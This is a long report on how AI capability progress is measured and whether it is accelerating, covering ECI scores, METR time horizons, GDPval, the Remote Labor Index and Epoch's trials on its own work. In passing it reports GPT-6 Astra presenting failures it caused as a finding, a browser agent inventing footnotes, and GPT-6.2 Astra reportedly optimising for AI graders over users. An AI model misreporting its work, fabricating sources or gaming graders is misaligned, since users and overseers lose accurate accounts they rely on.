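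Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same amount of warming, a benchmark point may represent a small improvement or a huge one. Lewis concludes that benchmarks can rank models but can't establish whether progress is speeding up.

ECI units are equal in the narrow sense that each multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This doesn't show that a rise from 140 to 150 is as useful to anyone as a rise from 100 to 110. Lewis's objection is strongest against claims of gradual acceleration, because smoothly stretching a scale can turn a straight line into a curve. It can't create a sharp bend at one date, so a sudden change of pace is better evidence of acceleration than a gentle curve.

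### Was GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4?

People who disagree about GPT-5 are often comparing it with different models. The table uses scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which fixes GPT-5's score at 150.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Release | ECI | GPT-5's lead | Lead divided by years between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
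| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 9.5 |

GPT-5 scored 2.9 points higher than o3, which was less than four months old when GPT-5 came out. The true difference may have been even smaller, because the interval for o3 extends to 148.5. Per year, OpenAI's models improved about as fast between o3 and GPT-5 as they had since GPT-4. People who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gained 21 points at once, but o3 users already had most of that improvement.

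The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is harder to measure because the public index starts in 2023. For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and gave InstructGPT, GPT-3's descendant, a score of 104.6. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on that version, about 21 points higher, which is slightly less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But InstructGPT's interval ran from 80 to 112, which is far too wide to tell which step was larger.

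Epoch AI also compared the two steps on benchmarks that people were paying attention to at the time, and found dramatic gains in both. But it deliberately chose tests on which the earlier model struggled, which made large gains likely. It also reported the gains only in percentage points, which it acknowledges is an imperfect measure.

A better comparison uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's.

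The 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took 34 months, which is 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. The 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, which is 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On this measure, OpenAI's progress was at least as fast in the second step as in the first.

The ECI gives a similar answer. When Epoch launched it, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, GPT-5's 23.8-point lead over GPT-4 implies a 27-fold increase, close to the 25-fold increase that METR's data showed. (The agreement is partly circular, since Epoch worked out the rule from models of the same period.)

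The ratio depends on METR's choice of tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, which probably explains most of the difference from the earlier ratio. The step to GPT-5 looks smaller than the step to GPT-4 with one set of tasks, but may well look larger with the other.

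### Epoch's search for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write small machine-learning programs. It uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant doubling time would appear as a straight line and a shrinking one as an upward curve.

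They fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict future ones badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to the early models only and measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the next six months. They then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process.

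On three of the four measures, curves that allowed progress to speed up predicted better than a single straight line. The pair of lines predicted best overall. In that fit, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

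WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent reinforcement learning. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change. Still, WeirdML tests programming, so the speed-up may not extend even to all programming.

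Epoch repeated the comparison for the ECI in September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

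The timing of the speed-up only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. In the earlier analysis that extended the ECI back to 2021, Epoch looked for the date when the trend in the best scores changed slope. The best fit was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the increase. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, which ended before the first reasoning model was released.

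Part of the mismatch may come from Epoch's method, which required the two segments to meet, so the fitted line could not jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September, the line would have to bend upward before then to reach the later scores.

But models without long reasoning were also improving faster by then. In Epoch's September data, the top score among these models rose 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain, and it is about four points lower in a later version of the index. Using that lower score, the second year's gain would still be more than twice the first year's.

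Epoch warns that several things changed within a few months. Developers began using more reinforcement learning in post-training and more computing for each answer, and models began to write out long reasoning. Progress was faster after the first reasoning models appeared, but they did not necessarily cause the speedup.

From then until June 2026, the pace hardly changed. The frontier rose 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Both rates are about 15 points a year. The scores up to that point are consistent with one increase in speed and no further acceleration.

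### Releases since June 2026

Epoch's September trend line can be used to forecast later models. Its prediction interval applies to the next model that sets a record, so models that don't set one may fall below it.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Trend line | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9 to 166.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 163.1 | 160.0 to 168.3 |
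| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | 160.5 to 168.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | about 168 | about 165 to 174 |

Progress fell slightly behind the trend over the summer. By 1 September, the trend line had reached 165.2 but no model had beaten Fable 5, so the best score was about ten weeks behind. Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record to 174, at the top of the predicted range, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a page of charts that draws on Epoch's data.

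Epoch had refitted the index in the meantime, which makes this comparison less reliable. GPT-4's score fell from 126 to 122 between the September figures and Globaia's. A shift of that size in Fable 5.2's score could put it in the middle of the predicted range or well above it. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.1* shows a best score of 173.

Comparisons are safer within one version of the index. On Globaia's figures, the frontier rose 28 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or about 12 points a year, and 24 points in the roughly 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or about 19 points a year. This acceleration depends heavily on Fable 5.2's score. If its true score were 170, the later pace would be about 16 points a year, little more than the rate before June.

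Globaia credits the November record to Fable 5.2 rather than to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra would need about 168 points to match Epoch's trend, and any score from 165 to 174 would fall within the interval.

Other indexes can rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. That index is less useful for measuring the pace of progress because its latest version covers only the newest models, which is why Globaia stopped using it for its long-term chart.

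### METR's time horizon

To measure a time horizon, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the model's time horizon is two hours. The model may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and it may fail some tasks that take people ten minutes.

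Lee gives a time horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was 6.2 months, so the pace has risen by a factor of about 1.7, similar to the increase in the ECI.

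However, METR's doubling times depend on which tasks it uses. When METR replaced part of its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, was based on different tasks again, so the increase from January doesn't show that progress slowed.

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least precise. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's older set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. With so few, a couple of lucky successes can move an estimate by hours. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The ends of that range are almost four doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at the November rate.

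Critics also question what time horizons measure. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that completing a task half the time is a low standard, and that the tasks cover software rather than intelligence in general. Time horizons at 80% success are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*. The objection to the 50% standard therefore applies more to how capable the models are than to how fast they are improving.

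Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, they involve no other AI agents, and few of them penalise mistakes or require the model to conserve a scarce resource. If real work were always ten times as hard for a model, its time horizon would be a tenth as long but would double just as often. The measured pace would be wrong only if the gap between tests and real work changed over time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap has widened, citing records of work inside OpenAI and Google.

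### Evidence from unreleased models

From August to October 2026, METR also examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

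The most direct evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to Globaia. The rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. These points aren't the same as Epoch's. Anthropic uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results link them to the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the group.

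Unreleased models continue the steeper climb seen in the public models, which makes a one-off jump less likely. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic's Claude Mythos arrived, with no change of pace before or after it. Anthropic had previously estimated an increase of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer models.

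When METR added other companies' models, the increase fell to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the pace of the whole field. Another is that the rivals' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the overall improvement, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Slow growth in that period would fit the almost flat year after GPT-4 in Epoch's scores. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A second speed-up since late 2025 is plausible, but the public evidence for it is weaker than for the one in 2024.

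### Shorter leads and more frequent releases

The best model now keeps its position for much less time than GPT-4 did. Epoch counted how long each model had the highest ECI score, from GPT-4's release to June 2026:

| Model | Reached first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
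| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

Since GPT-4, models that took first place have held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-5.1 held or shared first place among 146 models when it came out in November 2025, and about a year later it ranked 70th of 247.

Epoch counted any model with a higher score as the new leader, however small the difference. GPT-5 lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro, which scored less than half a point higher. Gemini 3 Pro, released 103 days after GPT-5, was the first model whose whole 90% interval lay above GPT-5. GPT-4 also lost the lead by only 0.3 points, so a stricter rule would lengthen both leads.

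Refitting the index can even change which model was ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5 in the scores Epoch used to count the leads, but by September it was 0.8 points below. On the September scores, Fable 5 had by then led for 84 days, longer than any model since o1, even though the frontier was rising much faster than in GPT-4's time.

A record that is soon beaten doesn't prove that progress is fast. If capability rises steadily and companies release models twice as often, each record will last about half as long and be beaten by about half as much.

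More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model once a year, its best public model is on average six months behind the internal one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to two weeks. The switch gives the best public model an extra five or six points on average, even though research hasn't sped up. This gain happens only once, so it can't permanently raise the rate of improvement.

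Testing more models also tends to raise the highest score by chance. If ten equally good models are each scored with a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Epoch scored about 100 models in the year after GPT-5.1, compared with 146 in the almost three years before that, so some recent records may be due more to chance than earlier ones were.

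In its April analysis, Epoch checked whether release frequency affected its results. It repeated the calculations with daily values that rose evenly from one record to the next, and again with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its main conclusions held both times, so frequent releases probably explain little of the speed-up since 2024.

### Does the speed-up extend to common sense and law?

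Epoch cautions that the three faster measures lean towards mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and a program can check the answers. Automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A developer can run a model's code against a set of tests millions of times, but each legal memo needs a grader with a rubric, and graders disagree.

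Multiple-choice common-sense questions are also easy to grade. The hard part is probably writing enough of them, because someone has to invent each everyday scene and make sure only one answer is sensible.

SimpleBench shows no clear speed-up in common-sense reasoning. The odds of a right answer, corrected for guessing, grew by 10% to 14% a month from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5, depending on which version of GPT-4 Turbo the leaderboard lists, and by about 12% a month from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Progress was fast in both periods, but a moderate change in pace could easily go undetected with only two steps on one test.

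Factual recall improved little when reasoning models arrived. GPT-5 is 21 ECI points above the first GPT-4o, but its reasoning model scored only 11 percentage points higher on SimpleQA. A model can therefore improve a lot on the general scale but only a little on a particular kind of question.

Models are getting better at legal work, but benchmarks don't show whether they are improving faster than before. On the multiple-choice bar exam, GPT-5.2 had few mistakes left to remove. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and Legal Research Bench leave far more room for improvement, and scores on both are rising. However, both appeared in 2026, long after the change of pace that Epoch found, so their scores cover too short a period to show a speedup.

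Epoch calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field. Many leading models now meet that condition in law, with LegalBench, Legal Research Bench and the Legal Agent Benchmark. To find out whether progress in law has sped up as well, someone would have to run GPT-4 and the models of 2024 on the same tests, including assignments on which most of those models would probably score close to zero.

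## Do gains on tests appear in professional work?

Gains on tests largely carry over to professional work. Models with higher test scores tend to do better on realistic work, and the best one now completes about two in five freelance projects to a standard a client would accept, up from one in 40 in October 2025. But an employer needs work that nobody has to redo, and in November 2026 the two strongest models fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

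### How a work sample differs from an exam

An exam question supplies the facts and has a known answer, and a candidate can often finish it in a few minutes. In a work-sample test, the model gets the brief and files a worker would get, like a price list or photographs of a flat. It has to return a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a report or a video. The job would take a professional hours or days.

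People who know the trade usually judge the result by comparing it with a professional's version, so every task has its own human baseline.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is a test of this kind for one profession. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each cover many occupations.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and private investigation. OpenAI chose the occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience modelled the tasks on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

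Brand and Burnham (2026) review three work-sample tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and report that the tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote in Excel from a list of prices. The quote must meet World Health Organization standards, which the model has to look up.

Experts then compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains that they rate the model's version as better than the professional's, as good or worse. The table shows how often they rated it at least as good. The first two scores come from Tangermann's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace*, and the other two from Brand and Burnham.

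| Model | Release | At least as good as the professional's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | just over 40% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | December 2025 | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74% |

In the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score rose about 26 percentage points and the odds rose about fourfold. In the four months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the score rose about 31 points and the odds rose a little under fourfold. Some of the second gain may come from the higher effort setting. Both gains are too large to be due to chance, because a score on 220 tasks has a standard error of about three points.

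GPT-5.2's 71% is 50% wins and 21% ties. If two equally good professionals tied that often, each would win or tie about 60% of the time, so GPT-5 was well below the professionals' level and GPT-5.2 was above it. Yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that AI's economic effects remained muted after GPT-5.2 reached that level.

One likely reason is that GDPval's tasks are more self-contained than real jobs. The prompt and its files contain everything the model needs except what it can find on the web, and the model never has to ask the client a question. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the public tasks have become easier over time. One is to write a forecast-style analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

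Experts also disagree about what good work looks like. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a subset of GDPval, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which reports the research company SemiAnalysis's criticism of the test.

OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. These gains don't extend the series in the table because the tasks are different. Outsiders also can't repeat the test because it is internal.

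### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered 550 projects and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects come from 23 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, and most need visual or audio work, such as product design, architecture or video editing.

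The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average was higher, at 29 hours, because some projects were very large. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, took 60 hours.

A project passes if the model's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three trained evaluators judge each project by majority vote. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

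Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. This is limited evidence that their evaluations are reliable, because nearly all the early work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best system was Manus, an AI agent that completed 2.5% of the projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, as Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported. Some 46% of the failed projects were of amateurish quality and 36% were incomplete. In 18% there were corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and in 15% the parts didn't match, as when a house changed shape between two views. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

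*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the record by July 2026 was 15.8%, set by Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. These scores correspond to 38 and 99 projects out of 240, up from 6 earlier.

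Scaffolding accounts for part of the rise. The first models had an hour per project, little relevant software and a budget of $30. Models in the July round had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. Their budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision.

Newer models still completed more projects under the improved conditions. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% of the projects and Fable 5 completed 15.8%, a gap about two and a half times its standard error.

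The next table shows automation rates alongside the models' ECI scores. The October ECI scores, which cover the four models between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | ECI | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 17.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
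| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, apart from ties on the ECI. This is fairly good evidence that gains on ordinary tests carry over to paid work. The evidence comes mainly from the two ends of the table, because the five models between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 are so close that chance could have changed their order. The ECI scores also come from different versions of that index.

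On freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1, a gain nearly six times its standard error. But success on freelance projects doesn't carry over equally to all professional work. On Artificial Analysis's legal test, Fable 5.2's score was less than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The test leaves out any job that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and any whose results take months to judge, so a rate of 41% doesn't mean that a model could do 41% of remote work.

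### Can a model do the judging?

Some work-sample tests, like the legal benchmarks, use models as judges. One is GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, which uses only the public tasks. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro compared pairs of models' answers, and Artificial Analysis converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The comparisons don't include professionals' work, so the ratings can show that one model beats another but not that either matches a person. A rise on GDPval-AA therefore does not establish a rise in the percentages from OpenAI's human graders.

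The Center for AI Safety measured how far a machine judge can go wrong. It built an agent that opened the files, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept them. It then adjusted the agent's threshold until its pass rate for four older systems matched the human rate of about 3%. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Human judges | Machine judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
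| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The machine judge gave GPT-5.5 a higher score than the 15.8% that human judges gave Fable 5. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer who only wants to know which of two versions is better.

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. Models are weak at operating such software, so a model used as a judge tends to miss the same errors that models make when doing the work.

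### Epoch's trials on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the November 2026 round, six models attempted real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the ECI.

An earlier round, in October, shows in more detail what kept models below that standard. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without help.

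In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch scored models' work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. At 65%, a manager would have either rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision.

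Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, although models with downloadable weights struggled even with that. The leading models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

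Taste was another weakness. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while a human designer given the same task drew a simple one.

Epoch had made a smaller attempt in February, when its researcher Anson Ho gave AI tools three of his own tasks and they failed at all of them. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters, but many of the page's predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted a newsletter article, but after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho would still have preferred to start again. ChatGPT's Atlas browser copied an article from one website to another but made up all the footnotes.

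The rounds don't give a numerical trend because the tasks and scoring changed, but there was one clear improvement. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and removed it from the October test. Dropping a task once models can do it makes the remaining score understate their progress, the opposite of the bias from rerunning only a model's failures.

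Eleven tasks at one organisation are also a small sample, and Epoch's standards may be higher than other employers'. But its staff know what work they would accept, while outside graders have to guess.

### Why good test scores can leave work unusable

A single fault can ruin a long piece of work, which is also why all-pass scores are so much lower than partial-credit scores. In GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, for example, one wrong setting undermined the conclusion.

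Single faults don't seem to be the main reason models fail on the Remote Labor Index. If they were, models should fail more often on longer projects, but the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken the freelancer. Models still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music, but could produce in minutes digital art that takes a person hours. Many early submissions were also amateurish, which suggests a general lack of skill more than isolated slips. Single faults probably matter more in work like coding and data analysis, where models can already do most of the steps.

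Another difficulty is that clients' instructions often leave out things a good professional would raise without being asked. Scale AI's research director, Bing Liu, told Tech Brew (2025) that current models are weak at handling ambiguous briefs.

In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. A model correctly told her that both dates qualify, but didn't warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past August 2027.

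Scores from February 2026 fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. The best model scored 74% on GDPval, whose tasks come with only the information they need. The best score was 30% on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work in which the model has to find the relevant files among many irrelevant ones. The APEX tasks are shorter, taking an expert about two hours each, but their designers used language models to make them harder, and the two tests have different scoring rules. Models scored only 4% on the Remote Labor Index at the time, even though its briefs are complete, so missing information can't be the whole problem.

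Training may also favour work that a program can check. Epoch's trials fit this idea, because models did better at coding than at designing experiments. Developers also have a commercial reason to focus on code. Ho compared about 1.7 million US software engineering jobs, at a median salary of $133,000, with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. But the need for automatic checking can't be a fixed limit, since the automation rate has risen quickly on videos, 3D models and other work that is hard to check this way.

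Finally, training and testing can reward work that impresses a grader without helping the client. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will value but poor at working out what the user wanted. At the media company Every, which tests new models on its staff's daily work, nobody who tried the model kept using it. The team found that it was worse at writing and stopped work on coding projects too early.

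Such reactions are weaker evidence than a blind comparison, and people working on hard mathematics and science problems were much more positive. Still, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company needed to do more to make its models pleasant to work with. GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 points on GDPval v2, so a higher work-sample score didn't guarantee that users would prefer the model.

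### Is the gap closing?

Work-sample scores other than the Remote Labor Index are also rising fast. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* includes two tests of long assignments with incomplete instructions, one in healthcare and one in finance:

| Change of model | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 4.4% to 28.4% | 11.8% to 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 11.2% to 31.2% | 18.3% to 36.5% |
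| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 22.0% to 48.3% | 23.8% to 42.5% |

All six gains are between 18 and 27 points, and they came from three different lines of models within a few months. In the first row, the odds of success rose more than eightfold in healthcare and more than fourfold in finance. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in such tests. The gains may also partly reflect training on similar assignments.

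Models have made much less progress in some fields. An attempt passes Surge AI's tax test only if it earns at least 95% of the rubric's points, and the best model passed 10.8% of the time. In SemiAnalysis's test, GDPx, models work in simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. One assignment requires them to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. When the test came out in November 2026, the best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

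A newer model can also improve at assignments without becoming more useful for ordinary questions. Fable 5.1 scored almost three times as high as Fable 5 on the healthcare assignments, but it scored lower on another Surge AI ranking, for which doctors, lawyers and engineers read each answer closely and check its citations. They gave Fable 5 1,099 Elo points and Fable 5.1 1,065, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. A gap of that size means they would prefer the older model in about 55% of direct comparisons.

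Comparisons of time horizons give conflicting evidence about whether performance on real work is falling further behind performance on tests. In February, Ho cited METR's finding that time horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than its main figures but doubled about as often, which would mean the gap is large but constant. Naam argues that the gap is growing. Inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The OpenAI figures cover only a few months at one company, and the Remote Labor Index covers many kinds of work but only just over a year, so neither settles the question for professional work as a whole.

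## What can be forecast from the pace of change?

Past progress is a good guide to how well the next model will predict text and a rougher guide to its score on an existing test. It is a poor guide to whether the model will manage a new kind of task. People who forecast test scores in 2021 and 2022 mostly expected too little progress. Forecasts for 2025 came much closer, but by August 2026 models were again doing better than one experienced forecaster had expected.

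### Scaling laws and the next model's loss

A model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used one to more than 400 training runs:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

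Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can always guess the next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow.

Hoffmann and colleagues' values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both numbers tenfold takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. A second tenfold increase in both lowers it only to 1.75. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from 14% to 16% and then to 17%.

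A developer can fit such a formula to small training runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. But the forecast holds only if the developer keeps the same training recipe. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study he funded of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, mainly because researchers had improved at filtering text and generating artificial text. Improvements like these change the constants in the formula, and the old curve can't be used to predict those changes.

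### Why the loss doesn't determine the score

We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) imagined that most of the abilities people care about depend on eliminating the last tiny fraction of loss above the minimum. In that case, the scaling law could hold for years while models gained almost nothing useful.

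The main evidence against this was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2. But nost pointed out that larger models are also better at guessing what the writer of a prompt wants, and that test scores don't separate this from real gains in ability. On most tests, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task.

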